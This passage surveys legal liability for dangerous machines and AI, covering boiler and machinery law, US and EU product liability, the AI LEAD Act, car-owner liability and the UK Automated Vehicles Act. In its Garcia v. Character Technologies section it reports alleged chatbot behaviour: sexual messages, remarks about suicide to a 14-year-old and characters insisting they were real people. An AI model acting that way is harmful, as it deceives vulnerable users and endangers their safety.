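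The duty could be very strict. In *John Summers & Sons v Frost* (1955), a worker injured his thumb on a grinding wheel. The wheel had a hood, with a gap so that people could use it. The House of Lords held that the employer had broken the law, even though a complete fence would have made the wheel useless. The law later became more flexible. The 1998 regulations on power presses require fixed guards as far as practicable, and then other guards or protective devices. But the duty still falls on the employer, who buys the machine, sets the pace of work and can pay for a guard.

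### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats of the early nineteenth century used high-pressure boilers, which often exploded. In 1848, the Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions since 1816, with 2,563 deaths, or nearly 80 a year.

In 1838 Congress passed a law to prevent steamboat boiler explosions. It required owners to have each boiler inspected every six months and to employ skilled engineers. If a boiler burst, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence against the owner in a civil claim. A captain or engineer whose misconduct or neglect caused a death could go to prison for manslaughter. But Congress set no standard of strength for boilers, prescribed no test and did not say what an engineer had to know. An inspector could look over a boiler, collect his fee from the owner and issue a certificate without finding out how much pressure the metal would bear.

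Congress replaced this scheme in 1852 after another series of disasters. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or split while it held cold water, which does far less damage than steam. Makers had to stamp their names on the boiler plates so that inspectors could trace bad iron to its source. Each boat needed a safety valve locked out of the engineer's reach, because engineers sometimes held the ordinary valve shut to get more speed. Federal inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke their licences.

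Surviving counts suggest that deaths from explosions fell from more than a thousand in the five years up to 1852 to a few hundred in the five years from 1854. The figures are rough, because early counts relied partly on newspapers and many boats had no full list of the people on board. Railways were also taking passengers from the rivers, and a few large explosions account for many of the deaths in any period. In April 1865, a boiler explosion on the *Sultana*, a badly overcrowded passenger boat with a newly patched boiler, killed more than a thousand people on the Mississippi. The fall after 1852 is large enough to suggest that inspection helped, but how much it helped cannot be determined from these figures.

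The 1852 law required engineers to hold a licence, but Congress did not rely on their good behaviour alone. The boat's owner also had to fit a locked valve that worked even if the engineer was reckless.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, takes the same approach to modern machines. It will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, which must be a person or a company. Importers must make sure that the manufacturer has met its duties before they sell a machine in the EU, and distributors must make their own checks. A business that alters a machine's hardware or software in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and so creates a danger that calls for new safeguards, takes on the manufacturer's duties for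 the altered machine.

The manufacturer begins by listing the hazards and estimating the risk of each. It must then deal with the risks in a fixed order.

1. Design the hazard out, or reduce it as far as possible.
2. Fit guards or other protective devices against whatever danger remains.
3. Warn users about the danger that the guards do not remove.

Warnings come last because they depend on someone reading and following them. The manufacturer must also plan for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", much as the Victorian court allowed for careless weavers. For example, if a worker might open a guard while the machine is running, the machine may need a switch that stops it when the guard opens. If the switch fails, the machine must stop or stay off.

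Before selling the machine, the manufacturer has to show that it meets these requirements, a process called conformity assessment. How independent the assessment must be depends on the type of machine.

| Type of machine | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most machines | The manufacturer |
| Certain riskier machines, such as chainsaws and hand-loaded metal presses | The manufacturer, if it fully follows the approved standards; otherwise an independent body |
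| The riskiest group, including vehicle lifts and some safety systems that use machine learning | Always an independent body |

The manufacturer then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and keeps the technical file for at least ten years. To decide which machines belong in the stricter groups, the European Commission considers how likely they are to injure people, how severe the injuries would be, how many people could be hurt and whether the injuries are reversible. These factors all bear on expected harm, and none concerns whether the machine has thoughts or feelings.

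### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The machine-learning systems in the strictest group are those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function, such as detecting a person in the path of a robot arm. Vehicle lifts are also in this group, while metal presses are in a more lenient one. Uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology is one ground for placing a machine in the strictest group.

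The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term plainly covers a system that keeps learning after its sale, but it is less clear whether it covers a camera system that was trained at the factory to recognise people and no longer changes.

Manufacturers of self-evolving machines have several extra duties. Their risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and might arise later as the machine's behaviour develops in the intended way. The control system must keep the machine within "its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Manufacturers must also prevent the machine, even while it is learning, from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could create a danger. Where relevant, the machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

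The machine's agency therefore adds duties, but the manufacturer still bears them. A limit on task and movement is easiest to apply to a robot arm, whose reach an engineer can measure, and would be much harder to write for a general-purpose AI agent.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until 2026, a machine with an AI safety system was due to fall under the detailed rules of both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplifies the AI Act, removed most of the overlap. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the Machinery Regulation's start date of January 2027.

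The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions, including those on risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Until then, manufacturers may use technical standards written for the AI Act to show that their systems are safe. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks, notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that much depends on what the Commission writes.

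In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) call the interval a two-year limbo. They object that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. They also worry that any further narrowing of "safety component" could take systems such as AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. The Omnibus already excludes AI that serves only to assist the user or improve performance, and it lets the provider determine the system's intended purpose. An emergency brake should still qualify, but a manufacturer might be tempted to describe a borderline system as driver assistance.

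"Limbo" overstates the gap somewhat. The AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products, such as lifts and toys, will not apply until August 2028 either. The Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems begin in January 2027 and require that a fault in a machine's hardware or logic must not lead to a dangerous situation, whether or not the machine uses AI.

Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift driver whose truck uses AI to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, and the system fails to recognise him and does not brake. They argue that responsibility should rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy such systems, not with workers. Machinery law already largely takes this approach. The Machinery Regulation places no duties on the driver as such, requires manufacturers to allow for foreseeable human error, and lets member states make further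 rules to protect people who use machines. Workers have some duties under national law, such as taking reasonable care, but they seldom choose the truck and cannot change the design of its brakes.

The driver might nevertheless struggle to show that the brake was at fault. For self-evolving systems, the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to make it possible to record data about safety decisions and keep that data for a year. But the data is kept only to show national authorities, on request, that the machine complies with the rules, and the Regulation gives the driver no right to see it.

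## Defective products: from the exploding bottle to the chatbot

Someone hurt because a forklift's automatic brake failed may have to explain what went wrong inside a machine that other people designed and built. American courts faced the same difficulty in the 1940s with exploding Coca-Cola bottles. They eventually made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, even if nobody could prove that the manufacturer had been careless.

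### The bottle and the lathe

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. The glass made a five-inch cut through nerves, blood vessels and muscle. Her case reached the Supreme Court of California as *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). She could not identify anything the company had done wrong, and a restaurant employee had thrown away the broken bottle.

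Most of the judges upheld her award under res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". This rule allows a jury to infer negligence if the defendant controlled the thing that caused the injury and such accidents do not usually happen without negligence. An engineer from the glass industry testified that makers tested about one new bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, when the normal pressure was below 50, and he called the tests "pretty near" infallible. The bottler did not repeat the tests on used bottles before refilling them. The court concluded that a careful bottler would have discovered a flaw in the glass and would not have put in too much gas.

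Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win but thought negligence was the wrong reason. The company had presented evidence that it took considerable care, which the jury was free to reject. Traynor thought the court was close to imposing liability without negligence and should do so openly. In his view, a manufacturer that sells a product knowing people will use it without inspecting it should pay whenever a defect in that product injures someone.

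Traynor argued that manufacturers can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring, while the public cannot. An injury can ruin a person, whereas a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. An injured person also seldom knows enough about a manufacturing process, which may be secret, to show where it went wrong. Finally, Traynor noted that shops were already liable without fault for unsafe goods they sold and could recover the money from their suppliers, so letting the customer sue the manufacturer directly would save a lawsuit.

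On its own, the argument about spreading costs would also justify holding manufacturers liable for accidents with sound bottles, since a large company could insure people against those too. But Traynor limited the manufacturer's liability to defects, and to injuries from "normal and proper use".

The Supreme Court of California made his view law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. He was using it to make a chalice when the wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. Experts testified that the machine's screws were inadequate, so normal vibration loosened its hold on the wood, and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. The jury awarded him $65,000.

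The manufacturer objected that Greenman had waited more than ten months to give it the notice that sales law required. Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, replied that the manufacturer's liability came from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and not from a contract of sale. Greenman therefore did not need to have bought the machine himself or to have relied on the brochure. Geistfeld (2003) writes in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* that Traynor helped strict product liability spread by separating product safety from contract law.

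A year after *Greenman*, in a case about a Ford car, the Supreme Court of California held that this liability covers defects "regardless of their source". A carmaker therefore cannot escape liability by blaming the supplier of a part. By the same reasoning, a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's AI model could not simply blame the model.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended, like a bottle with a flaw in the glass. The maker is liable even if it inspected every bottle as carefully as possible. A product has a design defect if its design creates a risk that a reasonable alternative would have reduced, so every unit is defective. A product has a warning defect if the maker fails to tell people about a foreseeable danger, or how to avoid it, when a reasonable warning would have made the product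 safer.

The Shopsmith's weak screws were a design defect. Many American courts would compare the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. Suppose that the weak screws cause one serious injury for every 5,000 machines sold, and that better fastenings would reduce this to one in 50,000 but add $3 to the cost of each machine. These figures are invented, but take the cost of an injury to be the $65,000 that Greenman won. The expected harm per machine is then

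- with the weak screws, $65,000 ÷ 5,000 = $13.00
- with the better fastenings, $65,000 ÷ 50,000 = $1.30

The better fastenings prevent $11.70 of expected harm for $3, so the original design is defective. If they cost $20, or made the machine so awkward to use that it was worth $20 less to buyers, the original design would pass this test. A manufacturer can also spread a loss by adding $13 to the price of each of 5,000 machines, which raises the $65,000 that one person would otherwise bear.

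This comparison is close to a negligence test, because the question is whether the maker should have chosen a different design. Strict liability is therefore strictest for manufacturing defects. Such defects are rare in AI products, because copies of a program seldom differ from what the developer released. Most complaints about AI products concern their design or warnings, so a claimant will often have to show that a safer version was feasible.

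### The EU Product Liability Directive

European countries have had strict liability for defective products since a 1985 directive, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* ends the disagreement by listing software, which includes AI systems, among products, along with electricity and raw materials. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

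The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer can be a person or a company. A business also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on someone else's product, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it. Using AI at work does not by itself make someone a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. She remains liable for mistakes in them, but under the ordinary rules for her own work.

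The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. It does not cover money that an AI agent loses for its user. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this gap with harm to people, for which a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable even if it was not at fault.

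A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its sale. For example, a robot lawnmower might recognise children when it leaves the factory but gradually lose this ability as it adapts to its owner's garden. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect lies in software it still controls or in its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A manufacturer that can send updates has control, so the lawnmower's maker would probably be liable. The same rule would cover most chatbots that run on their developer's servers.

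The Directive also addresses Traynor's concern about proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. A worker hit by a forklift could ask the court for the brake's safety data, which the Machinery Regulation does not entitle workers to see. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but in some situations the court will presume part of the case.

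| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable or ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
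| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A bottle that explodes in a waitress's hand is an obvious malfunction, but a chatbot's bad advice may be much less obvious because it can be as fluent as good advice. People harmed by chatbots will therefore probably rely more on disclosure and on the presumption for complex cases. In *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, the lawyers Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) expect the Directive to increase the number of claims.

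Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and several will be late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve others as having drafts. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, but on 4 December the Austrian parliament was still waiting for a government bill. Sweden's proposed law would start on 1 January 2027, according to the parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, injured people will generally have to rely on its older law for the time being, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties.

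### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The United States has no equivalent statute, so its courts have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The best-known decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims before trial, so it had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true.

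According to the complaint, Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with it. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the chatbot and died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

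Character Technologies argued that it provided a service and that strict product liability did not apply. Earlier American decisions gave this argument some support. Courts had refused to treat the ideas in video games, films and *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products, even when families blamed them for a death. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft taxi app as a product when a pedestrian claimed its design had distracted a driver, because that claim did not depend on ideas the app expressed.

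The judge applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia complained about what the chatbots had written, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages or let them report problems or exclude indecent content, and that it gave its characters human mannerisms. Some chatbots stuttered or insisted they were real people. In May 2025 the judge ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

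The judge also allowed the negligence claim to continue. She held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that they were in a position to control that risk. She reached this conclusion without considering whether the chatbot felt anything or meant any harm. She commented on its status only in a footnote, where she noted that a chatbot is not a "person" and so the Bill of Rights does not protect it.

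The case never reached a jury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the lawsuit, leaving them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms or contain any admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The 2025 ruling shows that one trial judge was willing to let such a claim proceed, but it does not bind other courts. Garcia never had to prove that the app's design caused her son's death.

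### The AI LEAD Act

A bill before the US Congress would settle whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. In a statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked why AI should be different.

The bill classifies AI systems as products and would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or unreasonably dangerous products. State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue, according to the National Law Review. A court could treat a breach of safety law as a defect. Developers often argue that a danger was too obvious to need a warning. The bill would make this argument harder to use when the user was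 under 18, according to PolicyRisk. Businesses that deploy an AI system would be liable if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it.

Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026. In June the bill was still with the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Hawley has also proposed a narrower bill with Senator Chris Murphy. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that it would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking.

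### Objections to treating AI as a product

Calling a chatbot a service is a weak defence if the only reason is that software is intangible. Traynor's reasons apply to an app as well as to a bottle, since the developer controls the design, can insure against claims and knows far more than users about how the app works. Free speech is a more serious difficulty. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises the judge for analysing the First Amendment only cursorily before declining to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If courts made authors and publishers strictly liable for dangerous ideas, many books would never be published.

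Separating an app's design from its content answers part of this objection, because a design feature such as an age check doesn't restrict anyone's ideas. But a chatbot's tendency to encourage a suicidal user is both a result of its design and a matter of what it writes. Under a strict reading of the *Garcia* ruling, a court might allow a claim about the missing age check but exclude one about the messages. The European Directive may raise a similar problem because, according to its preamble, information such as the content of an e-book is not a product.

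An AI developer's responsibility for a harmful output depends on whether it could foresee that kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted the particular output. Coca-Cola's bottler could not predict which bottle would explode either. In *Garcia*, the complaint alleged that Google employees had warned that people could read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and that Google had earlier refused, on safety grounds, to release a chatbot the two founders had built there. California has gone further and barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it causes.

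Some defects may be impossible to discover when a product is released. The Directive excuses a manufacturer that proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to find the defect. A developer cannot use this defence merely because it did too little testing, since the test is what science could have revealed. Countries may exclude the defence. Finland plans to keep excluding it, while Germany keeps it for most products. A German injured by an undiscoverable flaw in an AI system might therefore receive nothing under the Directive, while a Finn with the same injury would be paid.

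The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom JURIST quotes, objects that strict liability for AI could discourage systems that do more good than harm. Courts see the injured person but not the many people who benefited. Suppose each year a medical chatbot gives its users health benefits worth $10 million, causes $2 million of harm, and earns its developer $1 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it might shut the service down, and the public would lose a net benefit of $8 million.

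McGinnis's objection is strongest against proposals to make AI developers pay for harm even when their product has no defect, as a tiger's keeper must. Product liability requires a defect, and a comparison of designs like the one for the Shopsmith counts a product's usefulness as well as its dangers. If every feasible change that made the medical chatbot safer would lose more than it gained, a court using that comparison should not find its design defective. Judges may still underestimate benefits they cannot see. European lawmakers disagree about how much weight to give such worries. During an October 2026 dispute over reviving separate AI liability rules, a Green member of the European Parliament remarked that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

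### When the user makes a mistake

Developers often argue that the user caused the harm by misusing the product. In *Escola* and *Greenman*, Traynor wrote only of proper or intended use, but later American courts extended liability to uses that a maker could reasonably foresee. The Directive also refers to foreseeable use. Any developer should expect that some 13-year-olds will lie about their age to open a chatbot account. If an adult spends days defeating a chatbot's safeguards, the developer would have a better argument that no reasonable design could have stopped him.

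Warnings give makers limited protection. Under Florida law, a user who never read a product's warning cannot claim that the warning was inadequate, but may still claim that the design was defective. The Directive forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability by contract, so a chatbot's maker cannot use its terms of service to take away an injured person's claim. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes might still affect how much safety people are entitled to expect from it.

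Under the Directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but someone else's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. Suppose a forklift driver is going too fast and hits a colleague whom the defective automatic brake failed to detect. The colleague can claim full compensation from the forklift's manufacturer, which may then be able to recover part of it from the driver's employer under national law. If the law held only the driver liable, the manufacturer would have less reason to fix the brake on the other forklifts it had sold.

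## The motor car: from a 1907 Georgia ruling to driverless vehicles

In the early years of motoring, American courts often held only the driver liable. In *The Law of Automobiles*, Huddy (1909) reported as settled law that someone who lent a car did not have to pay for the borrower's accidents. One family whose child was killed by a borrowed car tried to get around this rule by comparing the car to a dangerous animal.

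### Lewis v. Amorous

One evening in September 1905, Percy Pybus drove a car at speed into children who were skating and playing on Washington Street in Atlanta, killing a boy named Branch Lewis. Pybus was 19, inexperienced and unlicensed. The boy's mother sued Martin Amorous, who owned the car, and the two men who ran the garage where he kept it. She said that Amorous's young son had let Pybus take it. The trial judge dismissed her claim without hearing evidence, and the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), with Judge Powell writing the opinion.

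Mrs Lewis's lawyers argued that Pybus was the defendants' agent and that they were therefore liable for his driving. Powell replied that letting someone take a car does not make him the owner's agent. The lawyers also argued that cars belong in the same class as "ferocious animals". Georgia had its own version of the scienter rule for such animals, as a later decision, *Wilburn Taft v. Vance Taft*, shows.

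Powell rejected the comparison. People should fear "the ferocity of those who drive them", he wrote, because cars are usually harmless "until human agency intervenes". He joked that Georgia paid its judges too little for them to own cars, but that some had ridden in one and knew how hard it could be to make it move at all. Huddy quoted the passage approvingly, but added that the car had by now proved practical.

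Powell's reason for blaming only the driver depends on his claim about human agency. A bull can leave its field and gore someone when its keeper is nowhere near. A car of 1905 needed a driver, so almost any injury it caused could be traced to something a person had just done with it. This reasoning would not apply to a car that drives itself. Anyone who cites *Lewis* to support rules on users therefore has to show that the machine in question still needs a user to make it dangerous.

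Powell also called Pybus "a conscious agent" to distinguish him from the children in an older line of cases, who had hurt themselves or others by playing with railway equipment that a company had left unguarded. Those children were conscious too, so consciousness was not what set Pybus apart. He was old enough to know better, so the law could hold him responsible, and a criminal court had convicted him of involuntary manslaughter.

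The case-law database Syfert marks *Lewis* as overruled, without naming the decision that overruled it. Georgia's courts did become stricter with owners. In *NuGrape Bottling Co. v. Knott* (1933), Judge Stephens held that an owner is liable for lending a car to someone he knows to be reckless and too young to drive legally. In *Burks v. Green* (1952), the Georgia Court of Appeals allowed a similar claim against an owner who knew the driver was unqualified. Under these rulings, Mrs Lewis would have had a much better case if she could have shown that the owner knew how Pybus drove.

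### Making the owner pay

Florida went further in *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920). A cashier at the Southern Cotton Oil Company drove a company car into Pensacola each day to do the banking and have lunch. On one trip he ran an errand for a young woman and hit Louis Anderson, who was riding a motorcycle. The company argued that it was not responsible for a private errand, but the Supreme Court of Florida upheld an award of $7,500 against it.

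The court agreed with Powell about parked cars, which it described as "almost as harmless as canary birds". It put wild animals and high explosives in a different class, because both can injure people without anyone operating them. Explosives feel nothing, so this classification doesn't depend on sentience. But the court thought a car on a public road was dangerous enough that its owner should be liable for the negligence of anyone he allowed to drive it. Lawyers call this the dangerous-instrumentality doctrine.

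The judges relied heavily on accident figures. Huddy had denied that cars were dangerous machines, and in his first edition he noted that they had caused only five of the 3,482 deaths reported to Chicago's coroner in 1905. In 1919 cars killed 420 people in Cook County, which includes Chicago, while railways killed 208. The court noted that Huddy had dropped the figures from his later editions but kept the conclusion. Two judges dissented, partly because they thought only the legislature should impose such a liability on owners.

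In *Herr v. Butler* (1931), a Florida court applied the doctrine to a borrower who neither worked for the owner nor lived with him. Carpenter described the doctrine as unique to Florida in the subtitle of *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952). The Supreme Court of Florida was still relying on the doctrine in 2012, and by then it also covered other motor vehicles that can cause serious injury.

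Florida's owners still face lighter liability than the keeper of a tiger, because they pay only if the driver was negligent. German law is stricter. Since 1909 the keeper of a motor vehicle has been liable for deaths, injuries and damage arising from its operation, even without proof that the keeper or driver was careless. Until 2002 a keeper could escape this liability by proving that the accident was unavoidable even with every care. Since then the main defence has been force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that no precaution could have prevented. If someone takes the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead, unless the keeper's carelessness made the taking possible. The statute caps what a keeper must pay when not at fault, and sets a higher cap for harm caused by an automated driving function.

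German uses the same word, *Halter*, for the keeper of a dog and the keeper of a car, but a separate statutory rule covers each, so no German court has had to decide whether a car resembles a dog.

The table applies each rule to the accident on Washington Street.

| Rule | Would the car's owner have to pay? |
|---|---|
| Georgia, 1907 | No |
| Georgia, after the later rulings | Yes, if he knew that Pybus was unfit to drive |
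| Florida, from 1920 | Yes, if he had allowed Pybus to drive and Pybus was careless |
| Germany, since 2002 | Yes, if he had allowed Pybus to drive, even if Pybus was careful |

### Licences, number plates and insurance

Powell remarked that Georgia, unlike many other states, had not yet passed motoring laws. Florida's 1917 law, which the court summarised in *Anderson*, shows what such laws contained. Owners had to register each car's maker, factory number and horsepower, along with their own name and address, and display two number plates. Children under 14 could drive only with the owner or a licensed chauffeur beside them. Chauffeurs had to pass an examination and wear a badge. Every car needed good brakes, lights and a signalling device.

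Even the rules about brakes and lights applied to people, because someone had to fit them to the car. The Florida judges quoted a New York decision that explained registration and number plates as a way to identify whoever was responsible after an accident. A group of British researchers proposed a similar register for robots, which a later section describes.

Identifying the responsible person helps an injured pedestrian only if that person can pay. A 19-year-old like Pybus probably could not have paid much for a child's death. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for car owners from 1927, and Britain's Road Traffic Act 1930 required drivers to insure against injuring other people.

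Britain has adapted insurance to cars that drive themselves. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a 2018 law makes insurers directly liable to people who suffer losses when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The injured person can therefore be paid without proving a fault in the software, which the insurer is better equipped to investigate. These provisions came into force in April 2021.

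### Driverless cars as dogs

By 2013 a few American states had passed laws on driverless cars, and lawyers were debating who should pay for their crashes. That year, Sophia Duffy and Jamie Hopkins suggested in *Sit, Stay, Drive* that the law should treat such a car like a dog, since both are property and act independently of their owners. Many American states make dog owners strictly liable for bites, and Duffy and Hopkins proposed the same liability for the owners of driverless cars.

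The comparison relies on the dog's agency, not its feelings. It is also practical because an injured person would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and car owners already carry insurance.

Its main weakness is that the owner of a driverless car has much less control over it than the owner of a dog. A dog's owner can train it, muzzle it or keep it on a lead. The owner of a driverless car can maintain it and choose where it goes, but the maker decides how it drives and can change this overnight with a software update.

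Suppose that a maker has sold 100,000 cars with the same flaw, and that the flaw gives each car one chance in 50,000 a year of causing a crash that does £500,000 of damage. The expected harm is then

- for each car, £500,000 ÷ 50,000 = £10 a year
- for all the cars, £10 × 100,000 = £1 million a year.

If the maker can correct the software for £300,000, the repair costs £3 a car and pays for itself in under four months. Owners can't make the repair themselves, so under strict liability for owners, each would pay about £10 more for insurance. Some might switch to a safer model if the difference in premiums were large enough to notice, but this is a slow way to get the flaw fixed. The maker would have a stronger reason to act if insurers could recover their payments from the maker, as British insurers can.

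The flaw also affects every car that runs the same software. An owner whose dog bites someone learns about that one dog and can muzzle it, but after a driverless car crashes, its maker is best placed to find out why and to stop the other 99,999 from crashing the same way.

Dog law is also an awkward guide because American states disagree about it. Some keep the traditional rule, which requires proof that the owner knew the dog was dangerous. Under that rule, the first person hit by a new model of driverless car could rarely show that its owner knew of the danger. Duffy and Hopkins wanted the stricter version, which doesn't require that proof, but German law had already imposed something close to it on car keepers for a century without any analogy to dogs. Their proposal makes most sense for a taxi company that runs its own fleet and can take a faulty model off the road.

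### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain put the duty mainly on the company behind the driving system. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the car or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a car that can travel this way safely and legally. The safety standard must aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

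Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", likely the carmaker or software developer. This entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and is generally responsible for making sure the car still meets the test. If the car can travel with no one on board able to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems on the way. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) compare this role to that of a bus operator.

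Other cars will drive themselves only for part of a journey, for example on a motorway. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" rather than the driver. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of the way the car drives itself, so they cannot be prosecuted if it speeds or runs a red light.

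The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must stay awake, fit to drive and off the phone, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance, parking, tolls and children's seat belts. The car may also signal her to take over. If it gives her 20 seconds' warning before the motorway ends, for example, she is immune during those 20 seconds but is then responsible for the driving, whether or not she has taken the wheel. The car must still cope safely if she does not respond. If it does not, for example because it swerves into another lane, she keeps her immunity for any resulting offence. She loses her immunity if she deliberately tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it was not authorised to.

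Under the Act, a self-driving car "commits a traffic infraction" if a person who drove in the same way would commit an offence or incur a penalty charge. Officials must assume that nothing can be proved about this imaginary driver's state of mind, much as Mr Justice Devlin had refused to consider whether an elephant had a guilty mind. Running a red light therefore counts, because it is an offence whatever the driver was thinking, but an offence that requires proof of intent does not.

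Although the Act describes the car as committing the infraction, the self-driving entity faces the consequences. The Secretary of State can order it to prevent similar infractions, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend the car's authorisation. If the infraction resulted entirely from the licensed operator's failure to meet its own duties, the Secretary of State cannot make these orders against the self-driving entity.

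A human offender's state of mind still matters. A company that gives the government false information about safety commits a crime unless it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions, and a senior manager who consents to the offence is also guilty. A user who sends a car onto the road with nobody able to control it, and without the necessary authorisation and oversight, commits an offence unless they had no reason to know this. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

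### London's first self-driving taxis

Much of this scheme is not yet operating. The Act forbids the Secretary of State to authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. In June, the transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026) opened a consultation on a draft and said the final version would go to Parliament in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers. For now, no car in Britain has an authorised self-driving entity, and no driver can claim the immunity.

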